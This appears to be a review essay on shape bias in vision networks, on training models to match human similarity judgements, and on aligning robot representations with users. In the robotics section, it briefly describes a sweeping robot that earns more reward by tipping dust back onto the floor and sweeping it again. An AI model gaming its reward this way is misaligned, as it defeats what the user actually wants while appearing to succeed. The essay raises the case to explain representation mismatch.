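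Contrast had the largest effect. A network whose training imitated only the development of contrast sensitivity reached a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for one whose training imitated only the development of acuity. Earlier attempts to train networks on an infant's view had concentrated on blur. Lu's team explain the result by noting that strong patterns tend to carry the overall structure of an object, while weak ones carry mostly texture. Blurring removes fine patterns whether they are strong or weak.

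The diet also made networks more robust. On the most severely damaged pictures, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network when the damage was noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate for damage such as compression and missing pixels. Under one standard adversarial attack, it scored 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. Training on the diet took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training and usually gave better results on natural kinds of damage.

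These gains are large, but relying on shape may not have caused them. If much of a network's training is on pictures without fine detail, it should do better when noise or compression ruins that detail, whatever it has learned about shape.

### Separating shape from variety

Repainted photographs have the same problem, because they make texture useless and also make the training set far more varied. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects with edge maps, black-and-white pictures that show only the edges in a photograph. Edge maps encourage a network to use shape without adding varied styles.

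The team trained copies of a ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet categories. All but the ordinary network trained first on altered pictures and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. Every copy reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The team then tested them on 100 cue-conflict images and on photographs with the 15 kinds of damage from ImageNet-C. The shape biases in the table are calculated from the team's counts.

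| Altered pictures in training | Named by shape | Named by texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

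Training on edge maps more than tripled the shape bias, but accuracy on damaged photographs fell by almost three points. Every network trained on repainted pictures did better on damaged photographs than the ordinary network. The most robust network was trained on repainted edge maps blended with the original photographs, which restored the texture. It had the lowest shape bias of all the networks trained on altered pictures.

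Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the networks robust and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. They suspect that repainting works because it changes a photograph's appearance a lot while keeping it fairly natural. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings.

One detail of their argument depends on how they measure shape bias. They call the edge-map network more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs because it named more pictures by shape, 46 against 34. By the usual formula, the second network is more shape-biased, because it almost never answered by texture. The 2018 explanation still fails if this result is taken to mean that networks become robust by ignoring texture, because the most robust network named 13 pictures by texture, nearly as many as the edge-map network.

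In another experiment, the team froze the filters of an ordinary trained network and adjusted only the settings that scale and shift its values between layers. Adjusting these settings on blurred pictures raised the network's accuracy on such pictures from 43% to 77%. This shows that ordinary training had already produced features that survive blur but had given them little weight. The result isn't a fair test of robustness, because the network was adjusted on the same kind of damage it was tested on. A similar adjustment on repainted photographs doubled the number of cue-conflict images that the network classified by shape.

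### Does shape bias predict robustness?

Mummadi's experiment covers a few training methods. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet alone but by different methods. Because the models shared an architecture, differences in architecture could not explain any link between shape bias and robustness.

They tested the networks on ordinary photographs, on damaged or unusually difficult ones, on renditions such as sketches and cartoons, and under adversarial attack. They then ranked the networks by shape bias and by each kind of accuracy, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

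The networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs, but shape bias had no other consistent relationship with performance across the tests. Among the networks without adversarial training, those with more shape bias did moderately better on sketches and cartoons, which lack the usual textures. The adversarially trained networks did best on these pictures and under attack when their shape bias was about 0.5.

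A network can also become more reliable without any change in shape bias. A ResNet-50 trained on 100 million extra photographs performed better overall than the ordinary version, but both had a shape bias of 0.21. Networks with some ability to use very fine detail, which people would struggle to interpret, tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that this detail could be a shortcut shared by several test sets, though they think it unlikely that so many different sets would contain the same one.

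Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that correlations like these can't rule out that shape bias helps in some circumstances. Their results for adversarially trained networks are also less certain because those networks were very similar to one another.

Adversarial training may raise both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarial training gives networks smoother filters, which block noise in individual pixels. The networks as a whole became more shape-biased, but most of their internal units favoured neither shape nor texture strongly and responded to simple patterns useful for both. Smoother filters would make a network less sensitive to fine texture and harder to fool with tiny changes.

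Results for noise suggest that relying on shape doesn't make models more reliable in general. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared models trained on differently altered pictures and found that those with more shape bias usually coped better with changes of style but worse with noise. Geirhos's shape-biased network, however, had coped better with noise. The results may differ because robustness depends on which alterations a network has trained on.

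### When the label depends on the surface

A preference for shape can hurt a model's performance when objects with different labels have similar outlines. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, with a version whose filters sample points three positions apart instead of adjacent points. A 3×3 filter then spans a 7×7 area, which encourages the network to use larger patterns. Both versions had been trained on ImageNet, and the researchers retrained only the networks' last layers on six small sets of pictures.

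| Accuracy | Sketches | Silhouettes | Anime faces | Traffic signs | Textures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 54.5% | 92.9% | 70.8% | 84.7% | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| Shape-biased network | 57.6% | 95.0% | 75.1% | 85.8% | 46.8% | 45.0% |

The shape-biased network gained between one and four points on the first four sets but lost 26.5 points on dog breeds, many of which differ more in coat than in build. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so both networks may have been trained on many of them, which could have exaggerated the gap.

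Sawada and colleagues propose a way to predict which image sets will benefit from a shape-biased network. They smooth away the fine detail in each picture and measure how similar the result is to the original, with 1 meaning identical. Sketches scored 0.999 and dog photographs 0.699. The team recommends a shape-biased network only when a set's average score is above 0.8.

The rule is only a rough guide. The team chose the threshold after seeing the results for these six sets, and the shape-biased network also did slightly better on the texture photographs, which scored 0.709. The team also tried a way to create shape bias that needs fewer resources. It leaves the filters unchanged and widens only the steps that pick the largest value in each neighbourhood. Among the four sets that scored above 0.8, this method improved accuracy on two (silhouettes and traffic signs) and reduced it on the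 other two.

### The case for shape after these results

Supporters of shape training can reply that many of these experiments tested a poor substitute for shape. A network can have a high shape bias because it ignores texture, even if it hasn't learned to recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts. They can argue that this ability makes people robust, and that networks trained on repainted pictures and edge maps may not have learned it.

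Lu's team have some evidence for this from IllusionBench, a set of scenes whose contents form a larger hidden shape, such as a medieval village whose buildings make up a cat. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures reached only 14.3%, although its shape bias on cue-conflict images was among the highest. DVD-S reached 36.2%, but still missed almost two-thirds of the shapes.

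Doshi's results are consistent with this, since models' ability to recognise visual anagrams predicted their robustness to noise better than their shape bias did. But the 86 models compared differed in structure, size and training data, any of which could affect both anagram recognition and robustness. When Gavrikov and Keuper compared networks that all had the same structure, many correlations from earlier work disappeared.

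One of Lu's control experiments could provide a better test. The team trained a network on the same mixture of clear and degraded pictures, but in random order instead of in order from birth to adulthood. It ended up less shape-biased than the network that had followed the natural order. Both networks saw the same variety of pictures, so comparing their accuracy in noise and fog would help separate the effect of shape bias from the effect of variety. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the network that follows the natural order also finishes on clear pictures, which could help it in other ways.

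The separate tests of contrast, acuity and colour partly support both explanations. Training with immature contrast sensitivity alone produced most of the shape bias and most of the robustness, as the shape explanation predicts. Training with immature acuity or colour helped mainly with blur and compression and hardly at all with noise or weather, which suggests that networks cope best with image damage similar to what they were trained on.

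For now, variety explains the results with repainted pictures better than shape does, though the developmental diet leaves open whether fuller use of shape also helps. Either way, shape bias is a poor target for a designer who wants a model to work in fog. Mummadi's team advise against making shape bias the main aim, and the designer can easily measure accuracy on foggy pictures directly.

### Using both cues

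A designer can also teach a model to use shape and texture without ranking them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, added cue-conflict images to the training set and gave each one two labels. For a chimpanzee's shape with a lemon's texture, the network had to report both "chimpanzee" and "lemon". If the two labels count equally, the error is

−½ ln p(chimpanzee) − ½ ln p(lemon),

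which is smallest when the network gives each a probability of one half. A network that ignored either cue could not reach this minimum.

With this training, a ResNet-152 gained 1.2 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 8.3 on the damaged pictures in ImageNet-C and 11.1 on repainted photographs. Training on repainted pictures alone, by contrast, reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. However, the conflict images also add variety, so the gain on damaged pictures may have the same cause as the gains in Mummadi's experiment.

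Another option is to train separate models and average their predictions. This works best when the models fail on different pictures, because a confident correct answer from one can then outweigh an uncertain wrong answer from another. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) compared ordinary networks with BagNets and with networks that saw only edges. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the correlation between two models' correctness on each picture was 0.58 for two ordinary networks and 0.21 for a BagNet and a network trained on one kind of edge map.

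Pairing two different kinds of model improved accuracy over the individual models more than pairing two of the same kind did. But the mixed pairs included weaker models. One kind of edge network scored about 86%, against 92% for an ordinary network, so a larger gain from combining models does not guarantee a better final result. Running two models also takes more computing power than running one.

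*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that rewording the prompt could shift some models that accept both images and text towards shape or towards texture, without retraining. The bias therefore depends on the language model and the prompt as well as the image model. Altering the image can also shift the bias strongly, but it greatly reduces accuracy.

Some comparisons with such models are hard to interpret because the prompt can affect the score. Lu's team report that GPT-4o named only 15% of the hidden shapes in IllusionBench, less than half the score of DVD-S. They told it to choose the best of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and did not mention hidden shapes. For a picture of a village that forms a cat, a label for the buildings is a reasonable answer. GPT-4o might have scored higher if it had been told to name the hidden shape, though no prompt can recover a shape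 that the image model has failed to represent.

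## What is gained and lost by training on human judgements?

Training on repainted photographs and line drawings encourages a model to rely on shape without asking people which things are alike. A designer can instead collect these judgements and train the model to agree with them. This constrains how the model groups objects, but not which features it uses to group them. For example, people group a lizard with an elephant although their outlines have little in common, so a model can learn this grouping without learning to rely on shape.

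*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) presented an early version of the idea. It gave each feature of a trained network a weight, chosen so that the weighted similarities between images matched people's ratings. Later researchers mostly used the odd-one-out task, in which people pick which of three pictures does not belong.

### From odd ones out to a training signal

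The main collection of such answers, THINGS, holds 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people recruited online. It uses one photograph of each of 1,854 objects. These photographs can form about 1.06 billion different triplets, so the answers cover fewer than one in 200.

To get a comparable answer from a vision model, researchers compute the similarity S of each pair of images by multiplying their representations number by number and adding up the products. The most similar pair stays and the third image is the odd one out. A formula turns the three similarities into probabilities. For images i, j and k,

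P(k is the odd one out) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

The loss for one answer is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the image that the person removed.

In the earlier example of the fox, the cat and the starfish, most people remove the starfish. Suppose a model's similarities are 2 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0.5 for cat and starfish. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76. The cat then has a 0.63 probability of being removed, the starfish 0.23 and the fox 0.14. Since people removed the starfish, the loss is −ln 0.23, or 1.46.

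Training then raises the similarity of fox and cat in proportion to 1 − 0.23, or 0.77, and lowers the other two similarities in proportion to their probabilities, 0.63 and 0.14. If the fox–cat and fox–starfish similarities swapped values, the starfish would have a probability of 0.63 and the loss would be 0.46.

### Why a direct fit does damage

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) applied this loss to trained models such as CLIP. They left the models unchanged and replaced each representation x with Wx + b, where W is a grid of adjustable numbers and b is a list of them. For a representation of 768 numbers, W has 589,824 entries.

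In what the team call the naive version, they chose W and b to minimise the odd-one-out loss plus a penalty on the size of W's entries. They then tested the new representations on few-shot learning and anomaly detection. *Few-shot learning* means fitting a classifier to a few labelled examples per class, here five. *Anomaly detection* means spotting pictures that do not belong with a given set, such as a dog among cats. The table gives the AUC for anomaly detection, and its third column shows the team's improved method, gLocal. All figures are for one large version of CLIP.

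| | Original | Naive fit | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on odd ones out | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection (AUC) | 0.902 | 0.928 | 0.952 |

The naive fit raised agreement with people by 13 points but lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points. Accuracy fell because people had rarely been asked to make fine distinctions, such as between a poodle and a spaniel. THINGS draws its triplets at random, so they usually contain three quite different objects, such as lemons, a telephone booth and a gazelle, and broad categories are enough to answer most of the questions. The penalty shrinks every part of W that doesn't help predict the answers, including parts that keep similar breeds apart. In a check of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, only 12.2% still had the same nearest neighbour (the photograph with the most similar representation)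 after the naive fit.

GLocal, short for "global-local", minimises

(1 − α)L_people + αL_local + λ‖W − cI‖².

L_people is the odd-one-out loss. The last term pulls W towards cI, a grid that multiplies every number in the representation by the same amount c, which leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. This term therefore preserves information that the human answers don't cover, which the naive penalty would erase. As a further safeguard, L_local turns each ImageNet photograph's similarities to all the others into probabilities, with most of the weight on close neighbours, and penalises W for changing them. The setting α controls the balance between agreeing with people and keeping the neighbours.

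With gLocal, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour. With the penalty but not L_local, 73.7% did, so the penalty accounted for most of the preservation. Agreement with people was almost exactly as high as under the naive fit, so the damage done by the naive fit had barely improved agreement.

The gains were largest where broad categories matter. In one few-shot test, the classifier sorted images into 13 very general classes, and the test images showed only kinds of object that were absent from its examples. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On a set of textures, two of the four CLIP models gained about half a point and the other two lost about a point. Networks trained on ImageNet labels improved on the general classes but hardly at all elsewhere. The team suspect that these networks had never learned the concepts people use to organise objects, and re-weighting cannot add them.

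As a control, they also trained gLocal on answers deliberately chosen to differ from people's. This either changed nothing or made the representations substantially worse, so the gains came from people's answers, not from the extra fitting.

### Ten million simulated answers

A grid of weights can only rearrange what a model already represents. Changing the model itself requires fine-tuning all its layers, but Lampinen and Greff explain that a powerful model fine-tuned directly on THINGS quickly overfits to its small set of images and loses many earlier skills. They are part of the team that designed AligNet to avoid this problem. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and *Nature* published the work in November 2025.

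The first step produces a *teacher*, a model used in place of people. The team froze a large SigLIP model and fitted W and b to the THINGS answers with a penalty like gLocal's. This raised the model's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. No model can exceed about 66.7% on these triplets, because people disagree with one another.

The teacher learned how divided people would be as well as what they chose. Most triplets in THINGS have no answer at all, so the team used a statistical model of the whole collection to estimate the split for each one. If p is the estimated share of people who would remove each image and q is the teacher's probability, the loss is

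Σ p ln(p/q),

added over the three images. It is zero only when q equals p. Suppose that 70% of people would remove the starfish, 20% the cat and 10% the fox. The model in the earlier example, with 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14, would have a loss of 0.51. A model that was certain of the starfish would also be penalised, since three people in ten would disagree with it.

In the second step, the program sorted ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs into clusters by their representations in the teacher. It then built ten million new triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for them. Students trained on randomly drawn triplets instead did consistently worse at learning from a single example.

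The third step is *distillation*, which trains other models, the *students*, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The loss has the same form as before but uses the teacher's probabilities instead of people's. A second term, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², penalises changes in the student's weights θ from their original values θ₀, again to protect what the model had already learned. The students included models trained on labels, on captions and on images alone.

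### What the students learned

The team collected a new set of answers, called Levels, from 473 people to test the students on finer and coarser distinctions. Some triplets show three different kinds of thing, some show three examples of one kind, and some show two of one kind and one of another. Five people answered each triplet, and a model's answer counts as correct when it matches the majority's. The arrows in the table point from the original model's result to its result after AligNet.

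| | Three kinds | One kind | Two of one kind, one of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| SigLIP, trained on captions | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without AligNet | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| One person against the other four | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

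Before AligNet training, ViT-B scored barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing on triplets of images showing three different kinds of thing. Its representations placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, lizards were close to other animals instead.

The students score higher than a single person in the first and last columns, but this doesn't make them better than people at the task. The target is a majority vote, and a model trained on estimates of the average answer can predict that vote better than any one voter. The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. Across three kinds of triplet, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was at most 0.18 before training and between 0.4 and 0.5 afterwards.

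AligNet trains models to agree with people, so the more interesting tests are of other abilities. The AligNet team fitted classifiers to the student models' representations, using one labelled example per class, on ten sets of images. Accuracy was higher after AligNet training in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of cat and dog breeds, DINOv2's accuracy was 2.7 times as high as before.

BREEDS tests distribution shift. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Every AligNet student improved on all four versions of this test. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. The gains were small for damaged photographs (1.8 points on average) and for sketches and sculptures (1.4 points), and the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. AligNet helps most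 with unfamiliar examples of a familiar category, and much less when noise or an artistic style hides the object.

The training had almost no effect on low-level similarity. In a test called BAPPS, people judge which of two distorted patches, for instance blurred or compressed ones, looks more like the original. The comparison used the models' early layers, where most scores changed by less than a point in either direction. A large effect would have been surprising, because THINGS contains nothing about blur and AligNet mainly changes later layers, but the result does show that the training did little harm at this level.

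### How much of the gain is human?

Distillation from a strong teacher can improve a student whether or not the teacher has learned from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP teacher, leaving out the human answers. Most of the improvement in the one-example tests remained. The human answers still helped in 80 of 110 comparisons, an advantage unlikely to be due to chance according to a statistical test, but the researchers attribute the few-shot gains largely to the teacher and the distillation.

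Some of the gain in agreement with people came without human answers. On three kinds of triplets, ViT-B's agreement rose from 36.1% to 56.2% when it was trained with a teacher that had not been aligned with human judgements, which was about two-thirds of its total gain. The same training lowered DINOv2's agreement from 57.4% to 49.4%, so DINOv2's entire improvement depended on the human data.

A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence that training on human answers changes which images a model represents as similar. The team compared two versions of ViT-B, one trained by the aligned teacher and one by the original, and selected the 200 pairs of photographs whose similarity scores differed most between them. When 49 people rated how similar the contents of each pair were, their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned version's scores and at −0.12 with the other's. But the team had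 told the raters to ignore superficial visual features, so the result shows agreement about what the photographs depict rather than how they look.

The paper's best evidence on distribution shift is that the SigLIP teacher itself improved on BREEDS when the team trained it on AligNet, although it already had whatever knowledge came from its unaligned version. This suggests that the human judgements helped, but the clustered triplets could also have contributed. The evidence that human answers make a model group things as people do is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make it more capable.

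### Judging appearance instead of kind

Training on people's judgements of how alike two pictures look also has different effects. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. Each triplet contains a reference picture and two variations of it, with roughly the same content but differences in pose, layout, colour, shape or the number of objects. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference.

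The training loss is

max(0, 0.05 − g),

where g is the amount by which the rejected variation lies further from the reference than the chosen one. Distance here is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.28, g is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the model has satisfied that judgement and training leaves the pair alone.

The fine-tuned models were better at several tasks that nobody had trained them for:

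| Task | Result after training on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | Lower error in 35 of 36 comparisons |
| Finding the same garment in a shop's photographs | CLIP's first result correct 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6% |
| Marking which pixels belong to which object | Better in 16 of 20 comparisons |
| Estimating distance from the camera | Better in 27 of 36 comparisons |
| Classifying natural photographs | Often worse, including on flowers and pets |

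Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the last result follows from the judgements. Two species of flower can look very alike, and a model that learns to place similar-looking pictures together will be worse at telling them apart. The same training should help a model find a particular dress in another photograph, because that task depends mostly on overall appearance.

AligNet, by contrast, improved one-example accuracy on the set of pets. Both methods use human judgements of similarity, but participants compared different kinds of object for AligNet and versions of one scene for NIGHTS. Describing a model as "aligned with people" is therefore not very informative unless we know what question the people answered.

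Sundaram's team fine-tuned models on the same number of triplets from other sources to check that the gains did not come merely from extra training. BAPPS patches and ordinary ImageNet categories made little difference to counting and garment search, and THINGS made both worse. The comparison is a little unfair to THINGS, since AligNet's developers found that training directly on it does damage that their longer procedure avoids. The datasets also differ in both their pictures and their judgements. Many NIGHTS triplets vary the number of objects, which may be why training on them improved counting.

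### Matching where people look

Designers can ask people which parts of a picture matter instead of which pictures are alike. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarises the best-known attempt, the *neural harmonizer*, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their method adds a penalty during training when the regions that most affect the network's decision differ from those that people found important in ImageNet photographs. The network still has to predict the labels, so the penalty is a form of regularisation.

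This constraint bears more directly on which features a model uses. A network that identifies a boat by the water around it would be penalized if people had marked the hull. But a marked region can contain several features. Within the marked part of a cat's face, a network could use the fur while people used the outline of the ears, and the penalty would be the same as if it had used the outline too.

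Training a model to agree with people in one way does not reliably make it agree with them in others. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared harmonized models, gLocal models and models trained on NIGHTS with people who were learning from images. None of the three methods made models consistently more like people in these tasks, although harmonization and gLocal raised accuracy on average. The kind of agreement also matters for interpretability, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) links to matching people's broad similarity judgements but not to relying on the same image regions.

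### Learning well without agreeing with people

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found a U-shaped relationship between a model's alignment with people and how well it learns from few examples. Highly aligned models learned well, but so could models with very little alignment, while those in between tended to do worse. This complicates the assumption behind these methods that moving a model towards people improves it.

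A simple calculation makes this less strange. Suppose the question is whether picture A is more like B or C, people give each answer equally often, and a model matches them on a share a of such questions. The information that its answer carries about theirs, in bits, is

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

This is 0.53 at a = 0.9 and zero at a = 0.5. It is 0.53 again at a = 0.1, because someone who knows that a source is usually wrong can reverse its answers. A classifier fitted to labelled examples could in principle do the same with a model's representations. But few real models are likely to invert human judgements so neatly. A model whose judgements differ greatly from people's may have organised its images by some other property that also predicts the labels.

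A model can separate categories well without relating them to one another as people do. Before alignment, ViT-L, the largest label-trained model in the AligNet experiments, agreed with people on only 35.5% of triplets showing three different kinds of thing, which was close to chance and the lowest score of any student model. On triplets showing two things of one kind and one of another, it scored 93.7%, the highest of any student model.

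The U shape suggests that higher alignment isn't always better. Moving a poorly aligned model halfway towards human judgements might make it worse at learning from few examples. High alignment may be one good way to organise images, but not the only one. But the models in that comparison had not been trained for alignment, as Muttenthaler and colleagues point out in the gLocal paper, so the curve doesn't predict what deliberate training will do. AligNet helped ViT-L more than the smaller models in its family. When learning from ten examples per class, ViT-L improved by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the smallest model. Designers have to measure the ability they want before and after training, since the alignment score doesn't show whether it has improved.

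### Whose judgements?

AligNet's ten million answers are all ultimately based on the 1,854 photographs in THINGS. Animals and vehicles are more common in these photographs than fruit, furniture and vegetables, and the team think this may explain why agreement with people's finer judgements improved for animals and cars but not clearly for the other three. THINGS also has only one photograph per object, so it can't show whether people would answer differently about a green banana or a chair seen from behind.

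The people giving the judgements are also a selected group. For Levels, its test dataset, the team used an online platform to recruit fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50 who were not colour-blind. These rules are sensible for a controlled experiment, but a good score on Levels shows only that a model matches that group. Few such volunteers would know which two of three skin lesions belong together. If they grouped the lesions by colour, training on their answers could teach a medical model to ignore the difference that matters for diagnosis.

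Datasets also treat disagreement in different ways. NIGHTS keeps only triplets on which six to ten people all gave the same answer, which makes the training signal cleaner but removes every case where people differ. AligNet keeps an estimate of disagreement, but only as a single set of probabilities for everyone. Sundaram's team warn that people's preferences may carry social biases, and that a model can absorb the biases of annotators who are not diverse enough.

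Its developers acknowledge that similarity may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, and that their models do not account for context, such as whether someone is filling a cupboard or packing a box. Newer work has begun to address context (*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, 2026) and the judgements of individual people (*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, 2026).

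Averaging can even produce judgements that no individual holds. Suppose people are asked to pick the odd one out of a wooden spoon, a metal spoon and a wooden ruler. Half of them always group by use and pick the ruler, and the other half always group by material and pick the metal spoon. AligNet's teacher would learn a probability of 0.5 for each of these answers, as it would if every person had been unsure. A model trained on those probabilities would be uncertain about a question that each person found easy.

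## What does a robot gain by seeing a shared room as people do?

A robot in a kitchen has to pick an object up as well as label it, and the person who asked for the object will notice any mistake and have to correct it. Each of these steps can go wrong if the robot and the person rely on different features, whereas an image classifier only has to produce the label.

### A mug in a knitted cover

Suppose a woman asks a household robot for the mug. The mug is on the counter in a knitted cover, with its handle sticking out, between a woollen hat and a glazed sugar bowl. The robot recognises mugs mainly by their glaze, because nearly every mug in its training photographs was glazed. The cover gives the mug the texture of the hat, so the robot brings the sugar bowl instead. This is a mistake, because people still call the covered object a mug.

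She points at the mug and asks again. The robot no longer has to find it, but the grasp can still fail. If the robot predicts from the wool cover that the mug is soft, it may grab it by the top and spill the coffee. A person would see the handle and the opening and expect a rigid container that might be full. But the robot also has to use the texture, because wool slips on glaze and a grip that would hold a bare mug may pull off the cover.

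Correcting the robot is harder still. The woman saw only a sugar bowl in its gripper and could not tell that the glaze had caused the mistake. She might think the robot had misheard her and repeat "mug" more loudly, which would not help. If a robot that relied on shape had brought a measuring jug, she could have guessed that it had mistaken the jug for a mug because of the handle, and asked for the smaller one.

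Also, the robot can interpret her correction only in terms of the features it represents. If it represents glaze and position but not handles, it could learn from "not that one" to avoid the left side of the counter.

### Why the user's features matter

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviews over 100 papers on robot learning and argues that robots should learn their users' representations explicitly. Its example is a robot carrying a coffee mug for a user who cares about efficient movement, the angle of the mug and its distance from her belongings. People judge the result by the features they care about, and they have the same features in mind when they demonstrate a task or correct the robot. The robot interprets these lessons using its own features, so if the two sets differ, it may learn the wrong goal.

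A standard example is a robot rewarded for each bit of dust it sweeps up. It can earn more reward by tipping the dust back onto the floor and sweeping it up again. Its representation includes the dust collected but not the dust added to the floor, so no reward based on it could express what the user wants.

Bobu and colleagues measure how well a robot's representation φ_R matches a person's, φ_H, by

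ψ = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R).

The sum covers all situations the robot and the person might observe. F is a grid of weights, so the first term measures how accurately weighted sums of the robot's numbers can reproduce the person's. The second term penalizes longer lists of robot numbers, because they offer more coincidental patterns to learn from.

Suppose the person cares about two numbers, the tilt of the mug and its distance from her laptop. A robot that represents only the tilt and the distance to the edge of the table scores badly, because no weighting of those two numbers can recover the distance to the laptop. A robot that keeps every pixel of its camera image has the information, but a weighted sum of pixels won't give the tilt, and there are very many pixels. A robot that represents five numbers, including the two she cares about, would score well.

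Few researchers have measured this kind of alignment. Bobu's team describe one comparison in which a robot learned features one at a time, directly from people, and recovered what those people cared about with a third of the error of a robot using its raw observations. The advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. The team conclude that better alignment always takes more effort from people, whether they give more demonstrations, define features or label examples.

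The argument has a gap, because the woman in the kitchen judges what the robot does, not how it represents the room. She would be happy with a robot that always brought the right mug upright, even if it found the mug by a chip in the handle. Shared features matter more when she has to teach the robot something, or when it meets an object unlike any in its training and has to guess what she would want.

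### Learning from ranked videos

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, turn the idea into a problem that a robot can approximately solve. They describe a representation φ by the comparisons it makes between videos of a robot at work. For a distance d, these form the set

S_φ = {(i, j, k) : d(φ(i), φ(j)) < d(φ(i), φ(k))},

which contains every triplet in which video j is more similar to video i than video k is. The problem is to find the robot representation φ_R that minimises

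ℓ(S_φR, S_φH),

where ℓ penalises differences between the robot's comparisons and the person's.

Nobody can inspect a person's representation or ask about every triplet, so the method, called RAPL, uses a sample. The user watches three videos and ranks them by how well the robot did the task. If she prefers i to j and j to k, the program takes j to be more similar to i than k is. It then trains the representation to give this answer a high probability,

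P = exp(−d_ij) / [exp(−d_ij) + exp(−d_ik)].

Suppose video i shows the robot lifting a mug by the handle, j shows it doing so clumsily, and k shows it putting a finger in the coffee. If the distances d_ij and d_ik are 2 and 1, P is only 0.27. Training reduces d_ij and increases d_ik. Once they are 1 and 3, P is 0.88.

The program measures the distance between two videos using optimal transport, which pairs up their frames so that the total difference between the paired representations is as small as possible. The robot earns more reward the closer its own frames are to those of a video the user likes. The pairing ignores the order of the frames, so a video played backwards gets the same score. This doesn't matter if the robot only has to avoid part of the counter, but it does if the robot has to put the mug down before pouring.

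Odd-one-out training also uses comparisons of three items, but here "similar" means similarly good. The answers teach the robot what matters in one task, not how the user would sort the objects in the room.

Tian and colleagues tested the method, RAPL, in simulation, with a formula in place of the user. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal, and the formula ranked pushing them together above pushing them one at a time. With RAPL, the arm succeeded about 45% of the time after 25 rankings and about 70% after 150, as often as an arm trained on the formula itself. No other method got much above 10% with 150 rankings, including standard *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a network to predict the user's reward directly from the same rankings. The standard method improved with twice as many rankings but remained well behind RAPL.

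In a harder version of the task, the table held red, green and blue objects, and the formula favoured pushing the oblong blocks and leaving the cubes, whatever their colour. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, so it had learned that shape mattered and colour did not. It learned this from the preferences in that task, though, and a user who wanted the red blocks pushed could have taught it the opposite.

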